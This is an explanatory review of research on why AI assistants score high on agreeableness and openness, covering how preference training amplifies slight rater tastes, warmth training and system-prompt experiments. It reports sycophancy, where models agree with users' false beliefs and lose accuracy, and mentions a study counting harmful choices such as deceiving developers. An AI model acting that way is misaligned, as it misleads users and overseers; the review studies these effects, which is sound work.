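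Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage a model became more agreeable without fully explaining why. Developers often train models on answers written by other models, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3 Think. If a model becomes more agreeable when it is trained to imitate another company's assistant, comparing its checkpoints can't show why that assistant wrote agreeable answers. Training for helpfulness, deliberate character training and the assistant's system prompt could all have had the same effect on those answers.

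## Experiments that change the training

To find out why trait scores change, researchers have varied the example answers or the pretraining text used to train models. There is also a theory of preference training, which predicts that even a slight preference for friendly answers can have a large effect on the finished model.

### How a slight preference grows

Preference training by reinforcement learning has two steps. Developers first collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives every answer *y* a numerical reward *r*(*y*). The usual assumption about how rewards relate to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

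probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If answer A beats answer B in a share *p* of comparisons, A's reward minus B's is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

The developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as, known as the reference model. A number β sets how heavily the training penalises that movement, so a small β lets the reward dominate. If training finds the best possible compromise, the new probability of each answer is

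π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y) ÷ β)

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without training a separate reward model.

Suppose every answer comes in a friendly and a plain version that are equally good, and raters prefer the friendly one 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a friendly answer by e^(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. If the reference model was friendly 20% of the time, its odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training raises the odds to 0.25 × 7.4 = 1.85, so the share of friendly answers becomes 1.85 ÷ 2.85, or about 65%.

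The result depends heavily on β.

| β | Share of friendly answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

The raters in this example have only a slight preference, and they never said how often an assistant should be friendly. The increase comes from optimising hard for that preference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their β is the inverse of the one used here.) For a property that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its share is

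p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where *p* is the starting share, m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(r ÷ β) among answers with and without the property, and Z is the average over all answers. If plain answers have a reward of 0, then m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.28. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.4 ÷ 2.28 = 0.45, which takes 20% to 65% as before.

Because of the factor p × (1 − p), the outcome partly depends on the earlier stages of training. If the reference model were friendly only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 7%. After pretraining or instruction tuning, the model must therefore already give a fair number of friendly answers for preference training to make them the norm.

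The calculation assumes that raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, that the reward model has learned their preferences exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. Shapira and colleagues concede that real systems only approximate the last two. The example also assumes that friendliness is unrelated to quality. If one friendly answer in ten were instead a bad answer that lost to a plain one 95% of the time, the bad answers' reward would be ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95), or −2.9. This would lower the average reward for friendly answers to about −0.1, below the reward for plain ones. Very light training would then make the model slightly less friendly. But with β = 0.1, the model would almost stop giving the bad friendly answers and would give more of the good ones, so the friendly share would still rise to about 63%.

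### What raters and users reward

Whether this happens in practice depends on what raters prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed human preference data. According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

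Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because those answers feel supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief and think the answer is right. A shared belief would produce sycophancy even if raters didn't favor supportive answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they don't test this.

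One experiment tested how often reward models favor agreement. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, so the reward models favored the correction on most questions.

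The direction of this gap predicted whether optimisation raised or lowered sycophancy. In a second test, an instruction-tuned model wrote several replies to each question and the reward model picked the best. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the instruction-tuned version. That can happen even if correction earns a higher reward on most questions, because questions on which the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects count for more than those on which it nearly always does the same thing.

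These results are about agreement with false statements, where a rater who rewards the pleasant answer gives up accuracy. Raters can reward an answer that is both kind and correct without giving up accuracy, so they could prefer kindness more strongly than agreement, but the experiment doesn't measure their preference for kindness.

Völkel and Kaya (2021) come closer to measuring a preference for kindness in *Examining User Preference for Agreeableness in Chatbots*. Thirty people in Germany each used three versions of a chatbot that recommends films. The agreeable version praised the user's choices and used words such as "together". The neutral one was polite but didn't react to the choices, and the disagreeable one told users that they had bad taste. All three followed fixed scripts, so only the wording differed.

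| Chatbot | How agreeable users found it (median, 1 to 5) | Wish to use it again (median, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 4.67 | 4.0 |
| Neutral | 4.13 | 4.0 |
| Disagreeable | 1.42 | 1.0 |

Users strongly rejected rudeness but showed no overall preference for warmth over plain politeness. They also rated the polite chatbot as quite agreeable. An assistant could therefore seem highly agreeable because its training removed rudeness, even if it didn't reward extra warmth.

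But a study of 30 people can't rule out the slight preference in the worked example. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split takes roughly 800 comparisons. Developers collect far more than that, so preference training can pick up a taste too weak to detect in a small user study.

The raters' own personalities may also matter. The more agreeable the participants considered themselves, the more they wanted to use the agreeable chatbot again (a correlation of 0.47). If that holds for raters, a company that hired unusually agreeable people to compare answers would end up with a friendlier assistant.

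### Training models to be warm

Training on example answers, without comparisons between answers, can also make an assistant warmer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had every chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five finished assistants (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o) to imitate the new replies.

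To measure warmth, the researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to compare how probable a reply was after "The friend said" and after "The stranger said". Warm replies are relatively more probable after "The friend said". By this measure all five models became warmer, mostly during the first two passes through the training data. Ordinary post-training had evidently not made them as warm as they could be.

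Training for warmth also raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. The abstracts of both this version and the one published in *Nature* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*) give a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.

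Any further training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen and the larger Llama on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower according to the main text, though a figure caption reverses the signs. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 3.1 8B got worse on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for length still left a 7-point gap in error rates.

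The comparison with the cold-trained models is good evidence that warmth itself caused the errors. Training for warmth also increased sycophancy, although the rewritten replies were supposed to keep the original content. In the persona experiments, by contrast, agreeable characters were often less sycophantic than the plain assistant, which suggested that the two traits were largely separate. A likely explanation for the increase is that the model learns what sort of character would write such replies, which is how Marks and colleagues explain other side effects of training. A character who is always comforting may also avoid telling people that they are wrong.

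Ibrahim and colleagues measured the warmth of the models' text rather than their Big Five scores. Their experiment shows that training on warm examples is enough to make a model warmer, but it doesn't show how much of an assistant's questionnaire profile comes from such examples.

### Training on the traits themselves

BIG5-CHAT does measure trait scores, and it also covers openness. Li and colleagues began with 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose Big Five scores were known. They trained Llama 3 8B on the posts so that it could write like someone high or low on a given trait. They then had a second model write replies in 10,000 everyday social situations. At each step, they multiplied the first model's scores for the possible next tokens by a chosen strength and added them to the second model's scores. This produced 20,000 replies per trait, half at the high level and half at the low.

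They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B on these replies, either by imitation or by DPO, with a reply showing the opposite trait level as the rejected answer. The table gives BFI scores for the larger model. Where there are two numbers, the first is the score when the aim was a high level of the trait, and the second is the score when the aim was a low level.

| Method | Openness | Agreeableness |
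|---|---|---|
| No personality instruction | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Ten example replies in the prompt | 4.0 / 2.5 | 4.4 / 2.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 5.0 / 1.8 | 4.9 / 1.5 |
| Training by imitation | 5.0 / 1.2 | 5.0 / 1.6 |
| Training by DPO | 5.0 / 1.5 | 5.0 / 1.8 |

For these two traits, training had only a small advantage over prompting. A one-line instruction already pushes both scores to the top of the scale, so training could only do better at producing low scores. It did so for openness but not for agreeableness.

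The trained models also still received an instruction naming the trait and its level, so the experiment doesn't compare training alone with prompting. To show that training had changed the default persona, a researcher would have to leave that instruction out.

The ten example replies lowered the model's agreeableness score from 4.6 to 4.4 when they were meant to show high agreeableness, and its openness score from 4.4 to 4.0 when they were meant to show high openness. The replies imitate how agreeable and open people write on Facebook, so these drops are some evidence against the idea that the assistant's profile comes from imitating ordinary agreeable people.

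Prompting worked less well for writing than for questionnaire answers. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini complete posts as someone high or low on a trait, and a separately trained classifier guessed the level. It was right 57% of the time for agreeableness and 64% for openness, where chance is about 50%. For posts by the model trained on Facebook data, it was right 81% and 82.5% of the time. The classifier had learned from the same Facebook data, which favors that model, but the gap fits the earlier finding that prompts change self-ratings more than behaviour.

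In BIG5-CHAT, the larger Llama scored 54.4 on a test of common falsehoods after imitation training for high agreeableness and 51.6 after training for low agreeableness. This seems to contradict the warmth study, but the two experiments used different opposites of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues used brief, neutral replies, whereas low agreeableness in BIG5-CHAT means writing like a hostile person on social media. Both trained versions also did worse than the model without this training, which scored 58.6. So an assistant may lose accuracy by moving away from its default in either direction, and the choice of what to treat as the opposite of kind matters a good deal.

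Character training starts from a written description instead of human examples. Besides the humorous persona, Maiya and colleagues trained ten others, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, in three open models. They report that the training shaped the persona more effectively than system prompts or steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations. Since the same procedure can produce a caring or a malevolent assistant, how kind the assistant is depends on what the developer writes in the description. If a company lists curiosity among its aims, as Anthropic did for Claude 3, this kind of training is a plausible source of high openness.

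### Changing the pretraining text

All of those experiments began with finished assistants. To test whether a trait comes from pretraining text, researchers have to change that text.

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining the Llama 3 8B base model on 11 mixes of text, such as court opinions, classic literature, biomedical papers and programmers' forums. They took about 69 million tokens from each source so that no subject had more influence just because more text was available on it. Each version then rated about a thousand personality statements on a five-point scale.

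| Version | Openness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 3.13 | 3.07 |
| Law | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Programmers' forums and code | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| Classic literature | 3.12 | 3.03 |
| Biomedical papers and Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.02 |
| Scientific papers and mathematics | 2.95 | 3.14 |

Agreeableness ranged from 2.86 to 3.14 across the 11 versions, and openness from 2.77 to 3.27. Every score is close to 3, the middle of the scale, and well below the human averages on the BFI, so none of these training texts produced a profile resembling an assistant's.

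The differences in agreeableness may also be mostly noise. A model's answers to individual statements had a standard deviation of about 1.3. If about 200 of the statements measure each trait, the standard error of a score is 1.3 ÷ √200, or 0.09. Eleven scores that differed only by chance would typically spread over about 0.3 points, and the agreeableness scores spread over 0.28. The openness scores spread over 0.50, so the subject matter may have affected them. This check is rough because it treats the answers as independent.

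Wang and colleagues attribute the scores to the style of the training texts. They suggest that the "we" of mathematical writing makes reasoning look cooperative and so raises agreeableness. But the version trained on programmers' forums scored low, even though the forums are also full of personal pronouns. They attribute that result to the frustrated tone of the posts. With 11 mixes and five measures of style, it is easy to find a plausible explanation for each result. The researchers describe the link as causal, but they varied whole collections of text rather than one feature of style at a time.

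The experiment is a weak test of inheritance because it adds a small amount of text to a model already trained on trillions of tokens, and because base models' questionnaire answers often mean little.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed the training text from the start of pretraining. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. In some versions, they added about 1% extra text describing AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, for example by declining to deceive their developers. In others, the extra text described AI systems behaving badly. The researchers then gave each model about 2,700 scenarios that matched the documents and counted how often it chose the harmful action. They also applied the same post-training, instruction tuning followed by DPO, to every version.

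| Extra pretraining text | Harmful choices, base model | Harmful choices, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 27% |
| AI systems behaving well | 9% | 13% |

Pretraining text about AI can therefore shape how a model acts as an AI, and some of the effect survives post-training. This is the best evidence here that an assistant can inherit part of its character from pretraining text. However, the effect did not extend to agreeableness or openness. The base models hardly differed on any of the Big Five traits on TRAIT, the scenario test that Lee and colleagues designed.

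Extra training text about well-behaved AI systems did lower the scores for two antisocial traits, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy. Post-training then removed most of this effect.

The added documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power, so it isn't surprising that they didn't change agreeableness and openness. Tice and colleagues also added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, but these reduced harmful choices much less than the targeted documents did. To test the cause of the high scores more directly, researchers could add many accounts of warm, curious assistants to the training data, or remove the existing ones, and then give the personality tests before and after post-training.

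### When later training overwrites earlier training

One result in the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that assistants simply inherit their traits from the base model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI systems made more harmful choices than the ordinary model before post-training, but fewer afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has been given clear examples of it. If the same is true of kindness, a base model's agreeableness score could be a poor predictor of the finished assistant's score.

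Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much later training preserves of what a model learned earlier, using opinions rather than personality traits, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They trained three base models on 11 mixes of the two groups' answers, ranging from only one group's answers to only the other's. Every model started with instruction tuning, and some then went through DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question against one another.

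On questions covered by the training, the models exaggerated the majority's answers. If 70% of the examples gave one group's answer, the finished model gave that answer more than 70% of the time. This happened after instruction tuning alone, so amplification doesn't require raters or a reward model. Reinforcement learning amplified the majority least when it came last, and DPO amplified it more, although both have the same optimum in theory. So in practice, the size of the effect depends on the training method as well as the preferences.

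The methods also differed in how well they removed an existing leaning. A second round of instruction tuning on a balanced mix brought the model back to an even split, whatever it had favored before. DPO on the same mix left most of the leaning in place, and it removed a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the answers opposed it. This could help explain why agreeableness rose during instruction tuning in Tulu 2 and then barely changed during DPO.

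Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on answers written by the opinionated models, and the smaller models picked up the opinions even though the training tasks contained no opinion questions. If traits spread in the same way, a model trained on another company's assistant could pick up its agreeableness from answers about code or arithmetic, and screening the data for warm language wouldn't prevent it. The comparison is loose, though, because an opinion question has a small set of possible answers, while kindness comes in degrees and affects almost every reply.

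### From possible causes to commercial assistants

These experiments show that several causes can produce a trait. Training on warm examples makes a model warmer, trait-specific training combined with an instruction can push a score to either end of the scale, and rewarding agreement increases it. None of the experiments shows that the cause it tested produced the kindness of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

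GPT-4o is the only commercial assistant among the models these researchers trained, and OpenAI had already finished it when they began. Training it on 1,617 conversations to make it warmer doesn't show how OpenAI made it warm in the first place. OpenAI's account of the overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025 is more direct evidence about a deployed product, but it covers one update, not the model's usual personality profile.

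A company could settle much of the question by training its assistant twice. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making a behaviour more common. They intend it for sycophancy, but the same formula works for friendliness:

penalty = β × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀)

In the worked example this is 0.1 × ln(7.4), or 0.20, which equals the reward gap. Subtracting 0.20 from the reward of every friendly answer would keep the friendly share at 20%. The company could train one copy with the penalty and one without it, then compare their agreeableness scores. If both scored equally high, raters' taste for friendliness in that round of training would not be the cause. However, the penalty requires an automatic detector of friendliness, and training for reward may teach the model kinds of friendliness that the detector misses.

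### What would reward openness

The theory of amplification applies to any property that raters prefer, so it would cover curiosity and imagination if raters liked them. But the evidence on raters and users described here concerns agreement and friendliness, and it isn't obvious that people prefer openness in answers to ordinary requests. A user who wants a spreadsheet formula gains nothing from an assistant's curiosity about spreadsheets, and an unusual suggestion is more likely to be wrong than a standard one. Instruction tuning may not increase openness either, since Lee and colleagues classified far more of Tulu 2's example answers as low in openness than as high.

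Preference training may even make a model less imaginative. Suppose a model asked for a story chooses equally among ten ideas, and raters are nearly indifferent, preferring one idea to each of the others 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, training makes that idea 7.4 times as likely as each of the others. Its share grows from 10% to 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 9), or 45%, and each of the others falls to about 6%. The effective number of ideas drops from 10 to about 4.2.

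The same training could still raise the openness score if raters like an assistant that calls itself curious. Users probably rarely ask an assistant about its interests, but a personality questionnaire consists entirely of such questions, so even a slight preference among raters for curious answers could raise the whole score. Training could raise agreeableness without such questions, because almost any reply can be more or less kind.

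Testing this would take two sets of comparisons. In the first, raters would choose between two equally useful answers to an ordinary request, one of which shows more curiosity or originality. In the second, they would choose between an answer that shows curiosity and one that doesn't, both responding to a question about the assistant itself. If raters favored curiosity only in the second set, preference training could be teaching assistants to call themselves open without making them more imaginative.

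## Experiments on system prompts

Testing whether a system prompt causes the high scores takes much less work than retraining a model, because a researcher only has to delete or replace a few words in the prompt and give the questionnaire again.

### Removing the "helpful assistant" instruction

For *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the BFI with a system prompt that called the model "a helpful assistant" and told it to reply only with numbers. They suspected that the "helpful assistant" description might influence the scores, so they repeated the test without it. The table gives the averages over ten runs of each version.

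| Trait | With the instruction | Without it | Change | Human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.15 | 4.16 | +0.01 | 3.9 |
| Agreeableness | 4.37 | 4.17 | −0.20 | 3.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.28 | 4.06 | −0.22 | 3.5 |
| Extraversion | 3.66 | 3.60 | −0.06 | 3.2 |
| Neuroticism | 2.29 | 2.21 | −0.08 | 3.3 |

Without the instruction, openness didn't fall, but agreeableness fell by 0.20 points, about a quarter of the 0.77-point gap between the model and the human mean.

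Huang and colleagues write that they see "significant deviation" after the removal, except for slight decreases in conscientiousness and agreeableness. That conflicts with their own numbers, in which those two traits changed the most. They probably left out the word "no", since they report no significant differences in the similar tests of wording and temperature. They don't give a significance test for the removal, but the standard deviation of the agreeableness scores was 0.18 in both versions, so we can calculate one:

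t = 0.20 ÷ √(0.18² ÷ 10 + 0.18² ÷ 10) ≈ 2.5

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a threshold of 1% throughout the paper, so the drop isn't significant by their own standard.

The temperature test gives another reason to doubt the drop. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.01, which should hardly affect the output, lowered agreeableness from 4.37 to 4.21, and at 0.8 it was 4.21 again. The 4.37 may therefore have been an unusually high result. If the baseline is 4.21, removing the instruction lowers agreeableness by only 0.04 points, or about 7% of the gap to the human mean.

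Ten runs per version are too few to rule out that the instruction produced the whole gap in openness between the model and the human mean. The best estimate is that the instruction had no effect on openness, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.27 to +0.29, and the gap was only 0.25.

### Prompts that researchers don't see

Huang and colleagues chose the phrase because OpenAI recommended it in its example code and many applications had copied it. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's default system prompt included the same phrase. A researcher who typed a questionnaire into ChatGPT would have been testing the model with that instruction, even without writing a system prompt.

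Researchers who run an open model on their own computers have more control, but they can still overlook a default. A chat template joins the messages into one text and marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. Some templates insert a standard instruction if the researcher leaves the system prompt empty. Of the four model families that Zheng and colleagues tested, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 had templates with a place for a system prompt, and the older Flan-T5 did not. "No system prompt" can therefore mean an empty field, a default sentence or no field at all, so a study should publish the exact text that reached the model.

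Researchers usually can't check a commercial app's system prompt, as with Bodroža and colleagues' scores for Gemini and Llama 3. The removal test suggests that a single bland sentence wouldn't change the scores much, but a long prompt describing a warm and curious assistant might.

Even an empty system prompt doesn't remove the assistant role completely. The template still marks the reply as the assistant's, and the model has learned in post-training how the assistant behaves. "You are a helpful assistant" may add almost nothing to that training, which would explain why deleting the sentence made so little difference.

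### Replacing the assistant with another character

A replacement prompt gives the model new information. Huang and colleagues also told GPT-3.5-turbo to be an ordinary person, a hero, a liar or a psychopath.

| Role | Openness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Hero | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary person | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Liar | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Psychopath | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Human mean | 3.9 | 3.6 |

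Huang and colleagues say that the ordinary person's results come close to the human averages. This is true of extraversion (3.1 against 3.2), but under the same instruction agreeableness stayed 0.6 points above the human mean and openness fell to 0.4 points below it.

Agreeableness may have stayed high because training made the model kind in almost any ordinary role. The model's portrayal of an ordinary person may also be kinder than the average person's self-description. Or the model may have kept choosing flattering answers because it was still given many statements at once and could detect that they were a personality test.

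The fall in openness may owe a lot to the design of the BFI. Suppose the ordinary person agrees less with everything, so that every raw answer drops by 1.2 points. Openness would fall much further than agreeableness, because fewer of its statements are reversed:

openness: −1.2 × (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = −0.72

agreeableness: −1.2 × (5 − 4) ÷ 9 = −0.13

The actual changes were −0.7 and −0.2. A questionnaire on careers supports this reading. The model gave high interest ratings to nearly every kind of work when prompted as a helpful assistant, and its ratings were 0.6 to 1.0 points lower in all eight broad fields when prompted as an ordinary person. However, a general drop in agreement should also have lowered neuroticism by about 0.3, but it stayed at 2.3. So less yes-saying probably explains only part of the fall in openness.

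The roles affected behavior as well as self-descriptions. When Huang and colleagues asked questions designed to draw out harmful answers, the psychopath and the liar gave unsafe replies more often than the other characters. Accuracy on a test of common falsehoods hardly changed, except for the liar, which did badly. Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found that none made the models significantly more accurate than having no role. A role prompt can therefore change a model's manner, and sometimes how often it gives harmful answers, without changing its factual accuracy much.

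### Asking for a trait directly

In other experiments, the prompt names a trait instead of a character. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, gave nine models prompts that described someone with a particular trait or with its opposite. The models filled in the BFI and wrote free answers to five short scenarios, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B rated those answers for personality. With prompts describing the trait, the average scenario scores rose close to 5 on all five traits. With the opposite prompts, scores on the desirable traits fell to low levels.

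Prompts had a weaker effect on the Facebook-style posts in *BIG5-CHAT*, perhaps because a scenario written to reveal a trait gives the model an obvious opportunity to display it, while the end of a Facebook post often doesn't.

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, tested whether such prompts change the results of teamwork. They put copies of a model into teams that wrote software, developed research ideas or bargained over the price of a product. A line in each copy's system prompt made the whole team either very kind, cooperative and warm or very unkind, uncooperative and cold.

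The unkind prompt had large effects. Without a personality prompt, questions, objections and suggestions made up 44% of what teammates said to one another in GPT-4o's coding teams, and the rest acknowledged a teammate's contribution. The unkind prompt raised that share to 93%, while the kind prompt lowered it only to 42%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share rose from 77% to 93% with the unkind prompt and fell to 68% with the kind one. DeepSeek V3.1 even acknowledged its teammates less often when told to be kind.

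Keluskar and colleagues think the models had little room to become more agreeable because their training already made them cooperative. This explanation fits the conversations but is harder to reconcile with the bargaining results. The table shows how many of the 100 negotiations in each condition ended in a deal between a buyer and a seller running on the same model.

| Model | Unkind prompt | Neutrally worded prompt | No personality prompt | Kind prompt |
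|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 16% | 37% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 10% | 31% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 7% | 18% | 26% |

The kind prompt nearly doubled the number of deals for GPT-4o and Claude. Keluskar and colleagues write that only GPT-4o's increase was significant, but Claude's 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (22 to 40% without the prompt, 50 to 69% with it). Another of their tables gives Claude's rate without the prompt as 40%, which would still leave a 20-point increase. The default assistant may therefore be almost as polite as it can be in how it talks, but still have plenty of room to concede more in a negotiation.

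The neutrally worded prompt tested whether the choice of adjectives affected the results. It described the agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus, which partly overlaps with low agreeableness, without calling them unkind. The agents reached deals less often than with no personality prompt, but the drop was much smaller than with the unkind prompt. Words such as "cold" and "harsh" therefore seem to make the agents more hostile than low agreeableness alone would.

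The unkind agents still bargained but rarely accepted offers. GPT-4o moved away from its opening offer in 90% of negotiations when prompted to be unkind, compared with 95% without a personality prompt.

Keluskar and colleagues report only a smaller test of openness, with the coding teams. Adjectives for high or low openness didn't produce a comparable change in how the teams talked or significantly affect how much of the project they completed. Writing software to a specification leaves little room for imagination, so this null result is weak evidence about openness in general.

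*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer look at openness in a newer model, GPT-5.2. The model held conversations with another instance of a language model under every combination of six personality prompts, three roles and three styles of expression. One personality prompt named no trait, and the other five each asked for a high level of one trait. The roles were a casual chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop and a customer there. Each of the 54 combinations produced 20 conversations in English and 20 in Japanese, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the personality that GPT-5.2 showed in them.

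The next table covers the English conversations with no particular style. It compares the prompt that asked for the trait with the prompt that named no trait, and gives the estimated share of the variation in scores that each factor explains.

| Source of variation | Openness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the trait | 25% | 5% |
| Role | 42% | 8% |
| Combination of the two | 12% | 2% |

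Asking for agreeableness made little difference, as in the coding teams. Unreliable ratings may be part of the reason, because a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed with Gemini less on agreeableness (a correlation of 0.50) than on openness (0.76). But the judges would probably also agree weakly if GPT-5.2 was agreeable in nearly every conversation, because they would have few differences to detect.

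Openness depended more on the role than on whether the prompt asked for it. GPT-5.2 came across as more open in casual chat than in the shop, even when the prompt named no trait. Operators often give an assistant a narrow job, so an assistant that scores high on openness on a questionnaire may show less of it in that job.

Nagao and colleagues measured what happens when a prompt adds a trait or a role. They did not compare a standard helpful-assistant prompt with no system prompt, so the direct evidence on removing that prompt still comes from the test on GPT-3.5-turbo.

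### Why a strong prompt doesn't explain the default

The psychopath prompt lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's agreeableness by 2.5 points, which shows that prompts can override the trait, but not that a prompt produced it. Removing the usual prompt, which does test whether that prompt produced the trait, lowered the score by 0.2 points at most.

People disagree about how much of an AI assistant's personality comes from its system prompt. Some assume that the prompt creates most of it, which is understandable when one sentence can turn the assistant into a hero or a psychopath. Others argue that post-training creates the underlying personality and that most system prompts only adjust it slightly, although an operator can use one to set up an entirely different character.

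Those who attribute the high scores to post-training point to open models, whose users can leave the system prompt blank. These models still act as AI assistants without a system prompt, and some claim to be ChatGPT although another company made them. This is good evidence that the assistant role doesn't depend on the current prompt. It is weaker evidence for post-training, because a model could have learned to call itself ChatGPT from web pages in its pretraining data. It is also evidence about the model's identity, and a model can identify as an assistant without being especially kind.

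Assigning a model a new character doesn't necessarily remove the trained assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to be an engineer. When asked directly whether it was a large language model, it answered that it was both a large language model and an engineer. If the trained assistant remains partly present under an assigned role, some of its kindness may remain too, which would fit the high agreeableness of the "ordinary person".

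### Crossing prompts with training

A researcher can compare the effects of prompts and training by testing a base model and the assistant made from it, each with and without a friendly system prompt. The agreeableness scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Model | No system prompt | Friendly system prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.2 | 3.5 | +0.3 |
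| Trained assistant | 4.2 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Effect of training | +1.0 | +0.9 | |

In this example, the prompt adds an average of 0.25 points across the two rows, and training adds an average of 0.95 across the two columns, nearly four times as much.

The interaction measures whether the prompt's effect depends on training:

interaction = (4.4 − 4.2) − (3.5 − 3.2) = −0.1

The prompt adds 0.3 points to the base model's score but only 0.2 to the trained assistant's. Training alone adds 1.0, so training and the prompt together raise the score from 3.2 to 4.4, rather than the 4.5 we would get by adding their separate effects.

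A negative interaction might mean that training makes a model less responsive to friendly prompts, but it can also occur because scores can't go above 5. The trained assistant starts at 4.2 and can gain only 0.8 points, while the base model can gain 1.8. The prompt raises the assistant's score by 0.2, or 25% of its possible gain, and the base model's by 0.3, or 17%. By that measure, the assistant responds more strongly to the prompt. Single statements have the same problem, since an assistant that already gives the highest rating to "is helpful and unselfish with others" can't rate it higher when a prompt makes it friendlier.

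An interaction this small is also hard to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.18, as it was in the removal test, ten runs in each of the four conditions give the interaction a standard error of √(4 × 0.18² ÷ 10), or about 0.11, which is larger than the effect. The researcher would need about 100 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the 5% significance level. Those runs would cover only one base model and one assistant, so the researcher would still need to repeat the comparison with other pairs.

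### A larger version of the design

Two models and two prompts can't show which stage of training matters or whether any prompt would have had the same effect. A larger experiment could test checkpoints from before midtraining and from after midtraining, instruction tuning, preference training and, if the developer uses it, character training. Each checkpoint would answer with no system prompt, a neutral one, a friendly one and an unfriendly one. All the checkpoints should receive the same sample dialogue, to put the base model in the assistant's role.

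The neutral prompt might say that the conversation takes place on a weekday and that replies should be in English. If it raised agreeableness as much as the friendly prompt did, friendliness wouldn't be the cause. The unfriendly prompt avoids the ceiling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it lowered the base model's score from 3.2 to 2.2 but the trained assistant's only from 4.2 to 3.7. Training would then have made the model harder to make unkind. The bottom of the scale couldn't explain the smaller drop, because the assistant started further from it.

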